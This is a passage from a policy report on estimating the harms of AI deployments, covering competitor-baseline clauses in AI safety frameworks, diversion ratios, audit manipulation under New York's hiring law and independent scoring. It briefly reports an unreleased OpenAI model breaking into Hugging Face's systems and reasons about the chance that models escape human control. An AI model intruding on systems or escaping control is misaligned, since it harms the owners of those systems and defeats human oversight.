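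The public body could also publish a standard wage effect for each post cut, much as the Joint Committee on Taxation applies a standard 25% deduction to estimates of cigarette tax. Each deployer would multiply that figure by the number of posts it cuts. At $20,000 a year per post, the agency's assessment in the example would show $12 million instead of nothing. However, a single figure would be wrong for many occupations and towns, and employers could learn to reclassify posts to avoid it. Elmendorf rejected a fixed rule for small bills because of the same weakness. Separate figures for broad occupations and regions would reduce the error. They would also need regular revision, because the wage effect of the next 600 cuts depends on how many similar cuts other employers have already made.

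## Testing the claim that a competitor would release it anyway

The harm from a new AI model depends partly on what other organisations do. A developer may argue that holding back a risky model would achieve little, because a rival would release something similar and people would use that instead. This is a prediction about how a market would react, so a developer who measures risk this way is no longer making a static estimate. The prediction also tends to favour the developer who makes it.

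Marginal risk is the risk a system adds relative to a stated baseline, such as a world with only existing tools or a rival's model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), written for the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined the use of rivals' models as the baseline. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which set out how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. At least six of the frameworks referred to a comparison with competitors: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

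Some of these references are weaker than others. Microsoft and Amazon said they would consider how much a model helps people beyond what other available tools already do. Meta's "critical" threshold applied only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model", so a rival model with the same abilities could keep Meta's below the threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic said outright that they might lower their own safeguards in response to a rival's actions. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

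### What the current policies allow

The clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. It applies if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and may then lower its own requirements on three conditions:

- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
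- It acknowledges the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. The text may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the framework to its new model on 1 September 2026.

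Anthropic's May 2025 policy started from a high level of protection but said the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures, because the extra risk from Anthropic "would be small". Anthropic reversed this approach when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company now starts from a lower level of protection and promises more only if rivals do the same or it has a clear lead.

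The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets out these promises in Appendix A. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could fully automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay if necessary while it keeps a significant lead |
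| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The two companies' policies differ in what happens when a company doesn't know what its rivals have done. OpenAI can't use its clause without that information, so its safeguards stay where they are. Anthropic's promises in the table don't apply without it, and Anthropic expects to lack it in many cases. Anthropic still has some unconditional commitments, including its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, and it says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations. But uncertainty about rivals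 no longer leads to stronger safeguards, as it did under Anthropic's old policy.

If Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with rivals, its policy also requires it to publish what it knows about their models and safeguards and how the comparison affected its assessment. If the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

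### The diversion calculation

Some of a model's users would otherwise have used a rival's model and faced its risks instead. The diversion ratio is the share of a system's use that would go to a rival system if this one were not released. The harm that a release adds is therefore

net harm = users × own harm rate − users × diversion ratio × rival's harm rate.

Suppose a hypothetical model would have 10 million users in its first year and cause one serious harm for every 100,000 users. The model itself would then cause 100 serious harms that year.

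| Diversion ratio | Rival's harm rate | Cases avoided at the rival | Net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Any | 0 | 100 |
| 100% | The same | 100 | 0 |
| 60% | The same | 60 | 40 |
| 60% | Half as high | 30 | 70 |
| 60% | Twice as high | 120 | −20 |

People who say "a competitor would release it anyway" usually mean that the release adds no net harm. If substitutes cause harm at the same rate, that is true only if every user would otherwise use one. If only 60% would, the release exposes the other 4 million users to the risk for the first time, and they account for the 40 cases.

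The last row shows why assessors shouldn't dismiss the argument automatically. A developer with a safer product can reduce total harm by drawing people away from a dangerous one. With a diversion ratio of 60%, releasing the safer product reduces total harm if the rival's model is more than about 1.67 times as harmful (1 ÷ 0.6).

If a competitor would have released an equally harmful system later and attracted all the same users from the seventh month, the first six months of harm would still be additional. Assuming steady use over the year, the net harm is 50 cases rather than zero. Releasing a few months earlier may matter little for a hazard that lasts decades, but could matter a great deal if defenders need that time to fix their software.

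### What a developer has to know about the rival

To fill in the formula, a developer needs to know what the rival's model can do, how well its safeguards work, when people could use it and how many would. The first two determine the rival's harm rate, and developers often struggle to measure them even for their own models. Williams and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with stronger protections before it had established whether the model needed them.

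A rival's published results may be incomplete, exaggerated, or based on tests that aren't comparable. Its safeguards are even harder to judge, because companies keep some confidential and outsiders can't observe all of them by using the product. Two companies can also get equally good protection from different methods. If a developer overlooks some of a rival's safeguards, it will overestimate the rival's harm rate and therefore underestimate its own net harm.

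Under OpenAI's framework, safety advisers deciding whether safeguards are sufficient consider the risk from other companies' models, using "any public evidence" of those models' safeguards. Public evidence may be all they can get, but it's a weak basis for the rigorous confirmation that the rival clause requires.

The diversion ratio is a separate problem. A developer could learn something from where its customers go during an outage, or from countries where it releases a product late, but ordinary customers are a poor guide to people who want to misuse a model. Williams and colleagues note that criminals may not know which model would help them most and may find it hard to switch, especially from a hosted service to a model they would have to run themselves. If 80% of would-be attackers knew about a suitable rival model and 75% of those could use it, the diversion ratio would be 60%, even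 if the two models were equally capable.

Comparisons are easier with models that anyone can download, because a developer can test them directly and knows they're already available. Companies have also sometimes evaluated each other's models. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared metric. That could help companies compare capabilities, but perplexity doesn't measure safeguards or where users would go.

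An assessor who lacks this information can still calculate the diversion ratio needed to justify release. Suppose the model would cause 100 serious harms, and its benefits would justify a net increase of at most 50. If the rival's model is equally harmful, the diversion ratio has to be at least 50%. If it is half as harmful, the ratio has to be 100%, which is hard to believe of any product. Where there is no evidence of diversion, the sensible figure to report is the full 100 harms.

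### The developers' case

Developers who compare themselves with rivals have a serious argument that an expensive safeguard on a second model may prevent very little if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere without protection. OpenAI gives this reason in its clause, saying that a rival's release could limit how much its own safeguards can reduce risk.

Safeguards can use a lot of computing power and delay development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. These pauses show that a leading developer can slow down for a while without waiting for its rivals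 to agree.

Anthropic argues more broadly that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each company would be better off if all were careful, but none wants to be careful alone. Williams and Freund largely accept this reasoning. They were initially unhappy that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but concluded that admitting its limits was better than maintaining a promise it wouldn't keep.

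The argument depends on how much influence a company would lose by waiting, and on whether it would use that influence to make AI safer. Both predictions are harder to check than a diversion ratio. An assessor should list the value of future safety research as a separate benefit, with its own evidence, instead of using it to reduce the estimate of harm.

### Harm that the comparison misses

The developers' case is about misuse, where someone who encounters a safeguard has a reason to look for another model. But Williams and colleagues note that the harm from accidents, such as bad health advice or a chatbot that worsens a user's mental illness, grows with the number of people exposed.

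Suppose that removing a safeguard from a model would lead to 200 additional serious harms involving that model. If all of them were deliberate misuse, and 60% of the people the safeguard blocks would succeed with a rival's model, removing it would add only 80 harms to the total across both models. If they were all accidents, it would add all 200, because a patient who receives sound medical advice has no reason to ask a worse chatbot. A company that relaxes every safeguard because a rival is careless about one kind of risk would therefore greatly underestimate the harm it adds.

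Two models with different strengths may also help an attacker more together than either would alone, so a second unprotected model adds danger even if the first is just as capable overall. The formula leaves this out because it treats the models as substitutes. It also fails for risks that don't depend much on the number of users. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%, however users are divided between them. With ten such models, it is nearly 10%.

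Even when the formula is right for each company, the companies' results can add up to less than the harm the industry causes. Suppose two developers each have 10 million users and their models each cause 100 serious harms a year. If each developer is right that its users would simply move to the other, both can report a net harm of zero, although together their models cause 200 serious harms. The 500 employers who each reported no effect on wages had the same problem. Williams and colleagues compare it to the case of a worker who gets cancer after exposure to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator can argue that its mine made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of the operators liable.

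Standards may also erode over time. One careless company could lead several others to lower their safeguards at once. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits this drop, but the limit still depends on how weak the careless company's safeguards are. Small increases in risk could also add up. If companies take turns releasing models and each accepts 10% more risk than the last, the risk is 61% higher after five releases (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), although no company accepted an increase of more than 10%.

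A fixed baseline prevents this drift. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, judges whether a model could help novices create known biological or chemical threats by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what people could do without the new model. Later releases by rivals can't make either comparison more lenient. But a fixed baseline doesn't show how much difference one release makes today, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to go ahead. Reporting comparisons with both the fixed baseline and the tools available today would let readers see the total risk and the developer's claimed share of it.

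### When a release changes what rivals do

The formula assumes that rivals would do the same thing whether or not the developer releases its model. But a release may push them to hurry, and a rival that cuts its testing short could harm its own users. The release may also show rivals a safeguard worth copying.

In the example with a diversion ratio of 60% and a rival half as harmful, the net harm was 70 cases. Suppose the rival keeps another 20 million users, among whom its model causes 100 serious harms a year. If the rival responds to the release by rushing out an update that is 30% more harmful, it adds 30 cases, which cancels the developer's credit for diversion and returns the net harm to 100. If the rival instead copies a safeguard that cuts its harm rate by 30%, the net harm falls to 40.

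Some evidence suggests that companies copy each other's safety policies. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's after it published the first in 2023. Clauses about rivals spread similarly. Anthropic broadened its original emergency clause in October 2024, Google DeepMind added a reference to other companies' practices in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. This order doesn't prove that anyone copied, since all three faced the same competition. Google DeepMind removed its most explicit sentence in September 2025, but kept the option of adjusting its security if public models with similar capabilities had weaker security. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's latest rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

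Agreements between companies could make rivals' behaviour easier to predict. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry needed to put competition aside to deal with safety risks (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards. If companies adopted such standards and let outsiders check that they complied, an assessor could test the claim that "a competitor would release it anyway". Until then, an assessor shouldn't treat the hoped-for agreement as a reason to expect rivals to be careful.

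### Coal, oil and a railway

US courts have examined similar claims about fossil fuels. The 1969 law that introduced environmental impact assessments requires federal agencies to consider the consequences of projects they approve. Agencies have sometimes argued that refusing a project would change nothing because other suppliers would provide the fuel instead.

In *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), a federal appeals court considered four coal leases in Wyoming covering about 2 billion tons. The bureau had assumed that if it refused the leases, other mines would supply the same amount of coal (a diversion ratio of 100%), so emissions would be the same either way. The court rejected this assumption as irrational and unsupported by the bureau's evidence. Removing so much coal from the market would tend to raise its price, and some power stations would then burn less of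 it. Even if other mines replaced 95% of the coal, total production would fall by 100 million tons.

Three years later, in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt*, another appeals court considered an oil project off the north coast of Alaska. The agency had modelled the market and concluded that refusing the project would increase emissions, because oil from countries with weaker environmental rules would replace the project's oil. But it had left out that a smaller world supply would raise prices, so people in other countries would use less oil. The court overturned the approval. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it counted the users it attracts from a more dangerous rival but ignored the people who would otherwise have used neither model.

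The Supreme Court has since given agencies more freedom. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. Opponents argued that the environmental review should have covered the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage in more detail. All eight justices who took part sided with the agency. The majority held that the agency didn't have to assess the effects of separate projects at other times or places, and that courts should give agencies substantial deference on a review's scope and detail.

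The decision didn't expressly overturn the two earlier rulings, though judges may now be slower to reject an agency's market analysis. None of the three cases binds an AI company that assesses its own model, but they distinguish between omitting an effect and relying on one. The railway agency left a remote effect out of its review, while the coal bureau relied on a market reaction, without good evidence for it, to conclude that its decision would make no difference. A developer that reports 100 serious harms and leaves rivals out may be overstating the harm its release adds. If it cites rivals to reduce that figure to zero, it is relying on a market reaction and needs evidence for the diversion ratio and the rivals' harm rate.

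## Keeping the estimates from being manipulated

A developer who reports no added harm because of what a rival is likely to do is using a predicted reaction in its own favour. An assessor can do the same with almost any reaction, because nobody has observed it yet and several estimates may look reasonable. This is the best reason to keep assessments static.

### The case for leaving reactions out

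The benefits agency can calculate its static estimate of 20,000 fewer wrong decisions from last year's files, and an outsider with the same files should get the same answer. To check a behavioural estimate, the outsider would also have to judge forecasts of how many people will apply, how alert reviewers will stay and how much fraud will follow. Lynch and Gravelle describe a similar contrast in taxation. Estimators can often work out the direct effect of a new tax rate quite precisely because they have good data on incomes and families. An estimate that includes growth also depends on how much people will work and spend.

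Each forecast gives an interested party another choice to make. Suppose the AI's supplier expects claims to rise by 5%, reviewers to catch 45% of errors, and no new fraud. The formula then gives

1,050,000 × 6% × 55% = 34,650 wrong decisions a year,

which is 15,350 fewer than without the AI. With 20% more claims, a catch rate of 30% and 3,000 payments to fraudsters, the same formula gave 53,400 wrong decisions, or 3,400 more than without the AI.

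Before launch, either side could defend its figures without inventing any data. If the catch rate drifted from 50% towards 30%, as in the earlier example, a trial that ended after eleven weeks would measure about 45%. Few people would have heard about the easier claims process by then, and a small pilot might have attracted no fraud. A claimants' group could reply with figures from another agency that had used a similar system for two years.

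| Rise in claims | Catch rate | Result with no new fraud | Result with 3,000 payments to fraudsters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 15,350 fewer errors | 12,350 fewer errors |
| 20% | 45% | 10,400 fewer errors | 7,400 fewer errors |
| 5% | 30% | 5,900 fewer errors | 2,900 fewer errors |
| 20% | 30% | 400 more errors | 3,400 more errors |

Six of the eight combinations show a benefit, so a supplier who was overruled on one input could still report a good result. The choice of inputs also makes comparisons unreliable. Two agencies using different inputs could buy identical systems and publish results with opposite signs, and a third agency might conclude that one product was better.

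Static estimates are also much easier for small organisations to produce. If an AI has a 6% error rate, a charity that handles 2,000 cases a year would have to re-decide about 1,700 of them to find 100 errors. The charity also has no network of offices across which to stagger a rollout, and probably no fraud investigators to consult.

Despite these advantages, the static figure of 20,000 favours the supplier more than any result in the table. Readers who know what static estimates leave out can allow for it, as defenders of these estimates can argue, but only if the missing reactions are about equally large for each option. They would not be if the agency were choosing between the AI and a training course for its staff, because the course would give fraudsters no new software to exploit.

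### Extra driving and US fuel-economy rules

US officials have argued for years over one behavioural input to fuel-economy standards, the rebound effect. When a car uses less fuel, each mile costs less, so people drive a little more. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the standards, has to estimate this effect because the extra driving uses up some of the fuel saved and leads to more crashes. A rebound of 15% means a 10% improvement in fuel economy makes people drive 1.5% more.

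The Obama administration's 2012 fuel economy rule assumed a rebound of 10%. In 2018 the Trump administration proposed cancelling planned increases in the standards and raised the assumed rebound to 20%. According to the proposal in the Federal Register (2018), cancelling the increases would save society more than $500 billion and prevent 12,700 road deaths over the lifetimes of the vehicles covered.

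The Environmental Defense Fund and Union of Concerned Scientists, two advocacy groups, argued that the evidence didn't support a 20% rebound. They said the government had averaged studies from before 2008 without giving better studies more weight. They also said it had used foreign data that it had previously considered of limited relevance, and had misread studies in which the rebound was shrinking.

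Small, a professor who commented on the proposal, pointed to a model in which the rebound changes with incomes and fuel prices. One version projected a rebound of 5.3% in 2025. Another, which Small considered more likely to be valid, projected 0.2%. That was the lowest figure in the dispute, a hundredth of the highest.

The standards themselves changed direction too. Under the next administration, NHTSA (2022) tightened them by 8% a year for model years 2024 and 2025 and by 10% for 2026. The second Trump administration then proposed relaxing them. For that proposal, NHTSA's *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2025) used a rebound of 15% and estimated a net benefit of $24.0 billion. NHTSA also recalculated the result with other assumptions:

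| Assumption | Net benefit with the lower setting | Net benefit with the higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound effect (10% or 20%) | $26.4 billion | $21.7 billion |
| Oil price | $36.1 billion | $19.6 billion |
| Response of vehicle sales and scrapping to prices | $17.5 billion | $37.0 billion |
| Effect of vehicle weight on safety | $1.3 billion | $46.7 billion |

The assumption about weight mattered much more than the rebound. Manufacturers can save fuel by making vehicles lighter, which changes the risk of injury in a crash. Moving from the low to the high setting for this risk changes the net benefit by $45.4 billion, almost ten times as much as moving the rebound from 10% to 20%. With the low setting, relaxing the standards would lead to 272 more deaths by 2050, whereas NHTSA's main estimate was 1,567 fewer deaths. NHTSA acknowledges that its estimates of the effect of weight are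 not statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

Surprisingly, a larger rebound reduces the net benefit of relaxing the standards in NHTSA's calculation, even though it makes strict standards save less fuel and cause more crashes. An official who wanted the result most favourable to relaxing them would have picked 10% instead of 15%. This doesn't prove that the rest of the analysis is unbiased, but it shows that critics need to rerun a model before they accuse someone of choosing an input to help one side.

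NHTSA's administrator signed the final version, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), on 25 September 2026. CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026) reports that regulators now expect vehicles to average 34.9 miles per gallon by model year 2031, down from their earlier projection of 50.4.

### Static audits under New York's hiring law

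Assessors can manipulate static estimates too. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers who use certain automated tools to choose or score job applicants. These employers must have an independent auditor check each tool for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results.

The audit calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, although the city's law sets no minimum. The calculation is static, because it uses existing data and doesn't account for how applicants or recruiters might adapt to the tool.

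Employers can manipulate scope most easily, because they largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of the law, found only 13 distinct audit reports. The researchers could not tell how many employers were breaking the law, since an employer with no report might have concluded that its tool was exempt, a situation they called "null compliance".

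Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected 44 reports containing 116 audits for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use applicant-tracking software. Such software often includes automated scoring, but not all of it falls under the law.

Employers and auditors can also influence the results through their choice of data. Auditors may use invented test data if there isn't enough real data, and they did so in 16% of the reports. In some audits, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. In others, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

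Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the audit leaves them out of the ratios. In the example above, suppose another 20 women applied but didn't state their sex. If the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 40 ÷ 120, or 33%, and the impact ratio would be 0.67. If it selected them all, the rate would be 60 ÷ 120, or 50%, and the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues calculated these limits for audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. They found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, or 28% under the milder assumption that missing applicants resembled the others.

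The law requires auditors to compare each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group, but they didn't always do so. Suppose a tool selects 50% of one group, 40% of a second and 36% of a third. The third group's ratio is 0.72 when compared with the first group, but it rises to 0.9 when compared with the second and no longer looks like a problem. At least one ratio exceeded 1 in 54% of the audits, which can happen only if the auditor didn't use the most selected group for comparison.

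Employers and auditors can also choose which period's data to use. Some 2024 audits apparently reused data from the same period as the previous year's audits, while others used newer data or a mixture. Some employers and auditors also posted the new report at the old report's web address, which erased the earlier results.

These problems don't show that employers set out to deceive anyone. Some look like mistakes or honest disagreements about vague rules, and 53% of the audits disclosed at least one ratio below 0.8. But an employer who wanted a flattering result had many ways to get one without predicting anyone's behaviour.

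Enforcement did little to discourage this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the city had found one. The city agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt's employer sells these bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

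The benefits agency could distort its static estimate in a similar way. Suppose half of the AI's 60,000 errors fall in the most complicated 10% of claims, and the supplier leaves those claims out of the test. The AI then makes 30,000 errors on the remaining 900,000 claims, a rate of 3.3%. If the agency applies that rate to all 1,000,000 claims, and reviewers catch half of the errors, it will expect about 16,700 wrong decisions. The reported benefit rises from 20,000 to about 33,300, far above any benefit in the earlier table.

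### Safeguards and their limits

A rule against modelling reactions would therefore remove only some opportunities for manipulation. Several safeguards could limit those that remain, whether or not an assessment models reactions.

An outside body could publish default values for the inputs before anyone calculates a result. Congress has a partial model. The House and Senate budget committees, the Congressional Budget Office and the White House budget office share 17 scorekeeping guidelines. Lynch and Gravelle explain that all four must approve any change. This prevents any one of them from rewriting a guideline because it dislikes a score. But the guidelines mostly settle how to classify spending and revenue, which is easier to agree on than how alert reviewers will be in a particular office.

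Suppose the default values for benefit systems were a 10% rise in claims, a catch rate of 40% and 2,000 payments to fraudsters. With these values, the agency would report 41,600 wrong decisions, 8,400 fewer than without the AI. If it had measured a catch rate of 50% over a full year, it could use that figure instead and report 15,000 fewer, as long as it also published the default result. Readers would then see that 6,600 of the 15,000 depended on that one measurement.

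Defaults create a new problem if agencies can choose when to depart from them. An agency that measured a catch rate of 30% would prefer to keep the default of 40%, while one that measured 50% would use its own figure. The two would report an average of 45% although the true average was 40%. To prevent this, every agency that has measured its catch rate should have to disclose it. The outside body would also need to update the defaults as AI systems change.

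**Treating favourable and unfavourable reactions alike.** By counting only helpful reactions, the supplier could make the AI look even better than it does in the static estimate. If claimants learn to write clearer applications and the AI's error rate falls to 5%, the supplier's other inputs give 28,875 wrong decisions, or 21,125 fewer than without the AI. A fair rule would require anyone who counts what honest claimants learn to consider what fraudsters learn too, and to apply the same standard of evidence to both. Proposals to score spending bills dynamically, as well as tax bills, rest on the same principle.

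Equal treatment shouldn't mean assuming that opposite changes have equal and opposite effects. Drivers may respond differently when fuel costs rise than when they fall, and Small's preferred version of the model was asymmetric. But in its 2025 analysis, NHTSA assumed that lower fuel economy would reduce driving in the same way that higher fuel economy increases it.

Running several models can show which conclusions depend on one set of assumptions, as it did for tax reform. But the Joint Committee on Taxation used three models for a tax cut in 2003 and only one for the 2009 stimulus bill. It may have had good reasons, but an assessor with a preferred answer could drop an inconvenient model, so assessors should fix the list before they know the results. Several models can also share the same mistake. If they all take their fraud figures from a pilot in which nobody attempted fraud, they will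 all predict too little fraud.

The agency's formula fits in a small spreadsheet, so the agency could publish it and let anyone change the inputs and see the result. Larger models are harder to make transparent. NHTSA posts its model, input files and results online, yet *Supporting Report for Environmental Defense Fund Comment* (Rykowski, 2018) called the model "not transparent". Users of the current version can change how many months of fuel savings buyers consider, but not the figures for how much fuel each technology saves.

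Familiarity with a model doesn't settle such disputes either. NHTSA had used earlier versions of its model for major rules since 2003, but it added significant new elements for the 2018 proposal (NHTSA, 2019). Anyone comparing an old result with a new one has to separate the effect of the policy from the effect of the new software.

Some details should stay private. An agency that published exactly which false claims its AI accepts would help fraudsters, and claimants' files contain personal information. The agency could give this material to an independent reviewer and publish the totals. Gerchick and colleagues recommend simpler measures that cost little: a central public collection of audits, a standard format that computers can read, and a ban on replacing old reports with new ones. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and processing New York's audits because the city had no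 central collection.

**Using independent scorers.** New York already requires independent auditors, but formal independence doesn't guarantee a demanding audit. One auditor announced whether tools had "passed" its standards, even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case in which it had failed one. An auditor who depends on employers or suppliers for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Independent scorers can also do poor work, as the gap between the city's one violation and the state's 17 suggests.

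### Who would do the Congressional Budget Office's job?

The Congressional Budget Office estimates the budgetary effects of bills but doesn't propose them. Members of both parties use its estimates and can complain about them in public, which makes it hard for the office to favour one side for long. NHTSA both proposes fuel-economy standards and estimates their benefits. The benefits agency would be in the same position as NHTSA if it assessed an AI system it had already decided to buy.

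Under all six AI assessment instruments described earlier, the deploying organisation, developer or platform makes the estimate. A regulator may see the result, but none of the instruments assigns the estimate to an outside body. An AI equivalent of the Congressional Budget Office would need access to unpublished data, a budget that AI companies and deploying agencies couldn't cut, and the right to publish without their permission. It would also need to hear from people with opposing interests, such as suppliers, staff unions and claimants' groups, before it set any default values.

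One outside body could hardly score every AI deployment, since companies and public bodies may adopt far more AI systems each year than the Congressional Budget Office has bills to score. It could more realistically publish default inputs for common uses, make its own estimates for the largest systems, and check a random sample of the others. A small charity could then look up a catch rate instead of running a year-long study, though it would need a simple way to show when the default didn't fit its work.

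Different institutions could take on the role in different areas. A national audit office is a good candidate for government systems because it already examines departments' records and doesn't run their programmes. The New York Comptroller's findings show how useful such audits can be, but audit offices usually examine decisions after the fact and would need new staff and powers to produce forecasts. In banking and insurance, the regulators that will receive assessments under the EU AI Act could compare firms' inputs and publish typical values. The UK's AI Security Institute can measure a model's capabilities, but has no special knowledge of how carefully a benefits office checks claims.

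The scorer must first know which systems exist. City & State (2026) reported in August on another state audit, which criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The city replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools, but a longer list can still omit tools that an agency wants to hide. The scorer could check the list against purchasing records and software licences. Agencies keep these for other reasons and would find it harder to leave tools out of them.

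## Reporting the estimates and checking them after release

An official has to decide whether to use the system, no matter who makes the estimates. The benefits agency now has several conflicting estimates.

| Estimate | Claims a year | Wrong decisions | Compared with no AI | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | | 5.0% |
| Static | 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 fewer | 3.0% |
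| With more claims and less checking | 1,200,000 | 50,400 | 400 more | 4.2% |
| With fraud, after retraining | 1,200,000 | 53,400 | 3,400 more | At most 4.5% |
| With fraud, before retraining | 1,200,000 | 56,400 | 6,400 more | At most 4.7% |

The last two error rates are upper limits because fraudsters' claims would also add to the total number of claims.

The estimate that includes reactions has the agency making more wrong decisions with the AI than without it, but getting a smaller percentage of its decisions wrong. An official might therefore reject the system or buy it, depending on whether they look at the number of mistakes or the error rate.

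Neither the error rate nor the count of wrong decisions is the right measure for every purpose. In the case with the most fraud, the agency makes 6,400 more wrong decisions but also about 193,600 more correct ones. Many of the correct ones would be refusals, which may help nobody. Suppose one in ten of the extra correct decisions gives money to an eligible person who would otherwise never have applied. These payments then offset the extra errors if each does about a third as much good as a wrong decision does harm. The agency can't tell from claim files whether they do. It should choose its main measure before the results come in and publish both, so that the supplier can't quote only the rate and a claimants' group can't quote only the count.

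### One figure, two figures or a range

Suppose the agency thinks there is a 50% chance of about 44,000 wrong decisions a year, a 25% chance of 53,400 and a 25% chance of 56,400. The first figure is for the milder case, where the catch rate falls to 39% and fraud is negligible. The agency could report these estimates in three ways.

A single combined figure would be the average, 49,450, or 550 fewer wrong decisions than without the AI. This suits a yes/no decision, since any positive benefit means yes. Elmendorf says Congress's scorekeepers publish single figures partly because the budget rules depend on them, and partly because uncertainty is often hard to measure. But a reader who sees only the 550 can't tell that the agency considers harm as likely as benefit. A modest change in the probabilities would also reverse the answer. If the chance of the milder case were 40% and the other two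 were 30% each, the average would be 50,540 and the answer would be no.

Alternatively, the agency could report the static figure, which outsiders can check, and describe the reactions in a supplement. The static figure of 20,000 fewer errors would clearly favor deployment. The supplement would affect the decision only if somebody read it, and Elmendorf expected lawmakers to neglect such supplements. A rule could require the agency to take it into account. For example, the agency could base its decision on the static figure unless the supplement identifies a plausible reaction that would reverse the result, in which case the agency could proceed only in stages.

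The third format is a range of scenarios, here from 44,000 to 56,400. It shows the uncertainty most fully but doesn't settle whether to buy the AI. An official who goes by the average would buy it, and one who guards against the worst case would reject it. The average is a reasonable guide if the agency can switch the system off quickly and repair its mistakes, but the worst case deserves more weight if it can't. Unless the agency chooses a rule beforehand, each side will quote the end of the range it prefers.

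Readers also need to know what share of likely outcomes a range is meant to cover. Elmendorf notes that the Congressional Budget Office tries to set its ranges for economic variables to cover roughly the middle two-thirds of likely values. About one outcome in three should therefore fall outside the range, and anyone who treats the ends as limits will be too confident.

For most deployments, the first page should show the static figure next to the figure with reactions, along with the range and the break-even value of the least certain input. This adds one table. An official can still base the decision on one number, but will also see what that number leaves out.

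### When a supplement is worth requiring

Estimating and explaining reactions takes staff away from other work. Elmendorf says Congress has been reluctant to accept fewer estimates in exchange for better explanations. A threshold limits this work, as Congress's threshold of 0.25% of GDP does for bills. That threshold would be about $70 billion in 2025, based on projections made in 2015.

A dollar threshold suits a budget score, which measures dollars, but it fits AI deployments poorly because a system's price is only weakly related to the harm it can do. A $30 million system that schedules repairs to government buildings would exceed a $1 million threshold, while a $200,000 tool that advises on removing children from their families would fall below it. Converting the harm into money wouldn't help much, since officials would have to agree on a dollar value for a wrongful removal before they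 knew whether the rule applied. An agency could also split a purchase into several small contracts to stay under the threshold.

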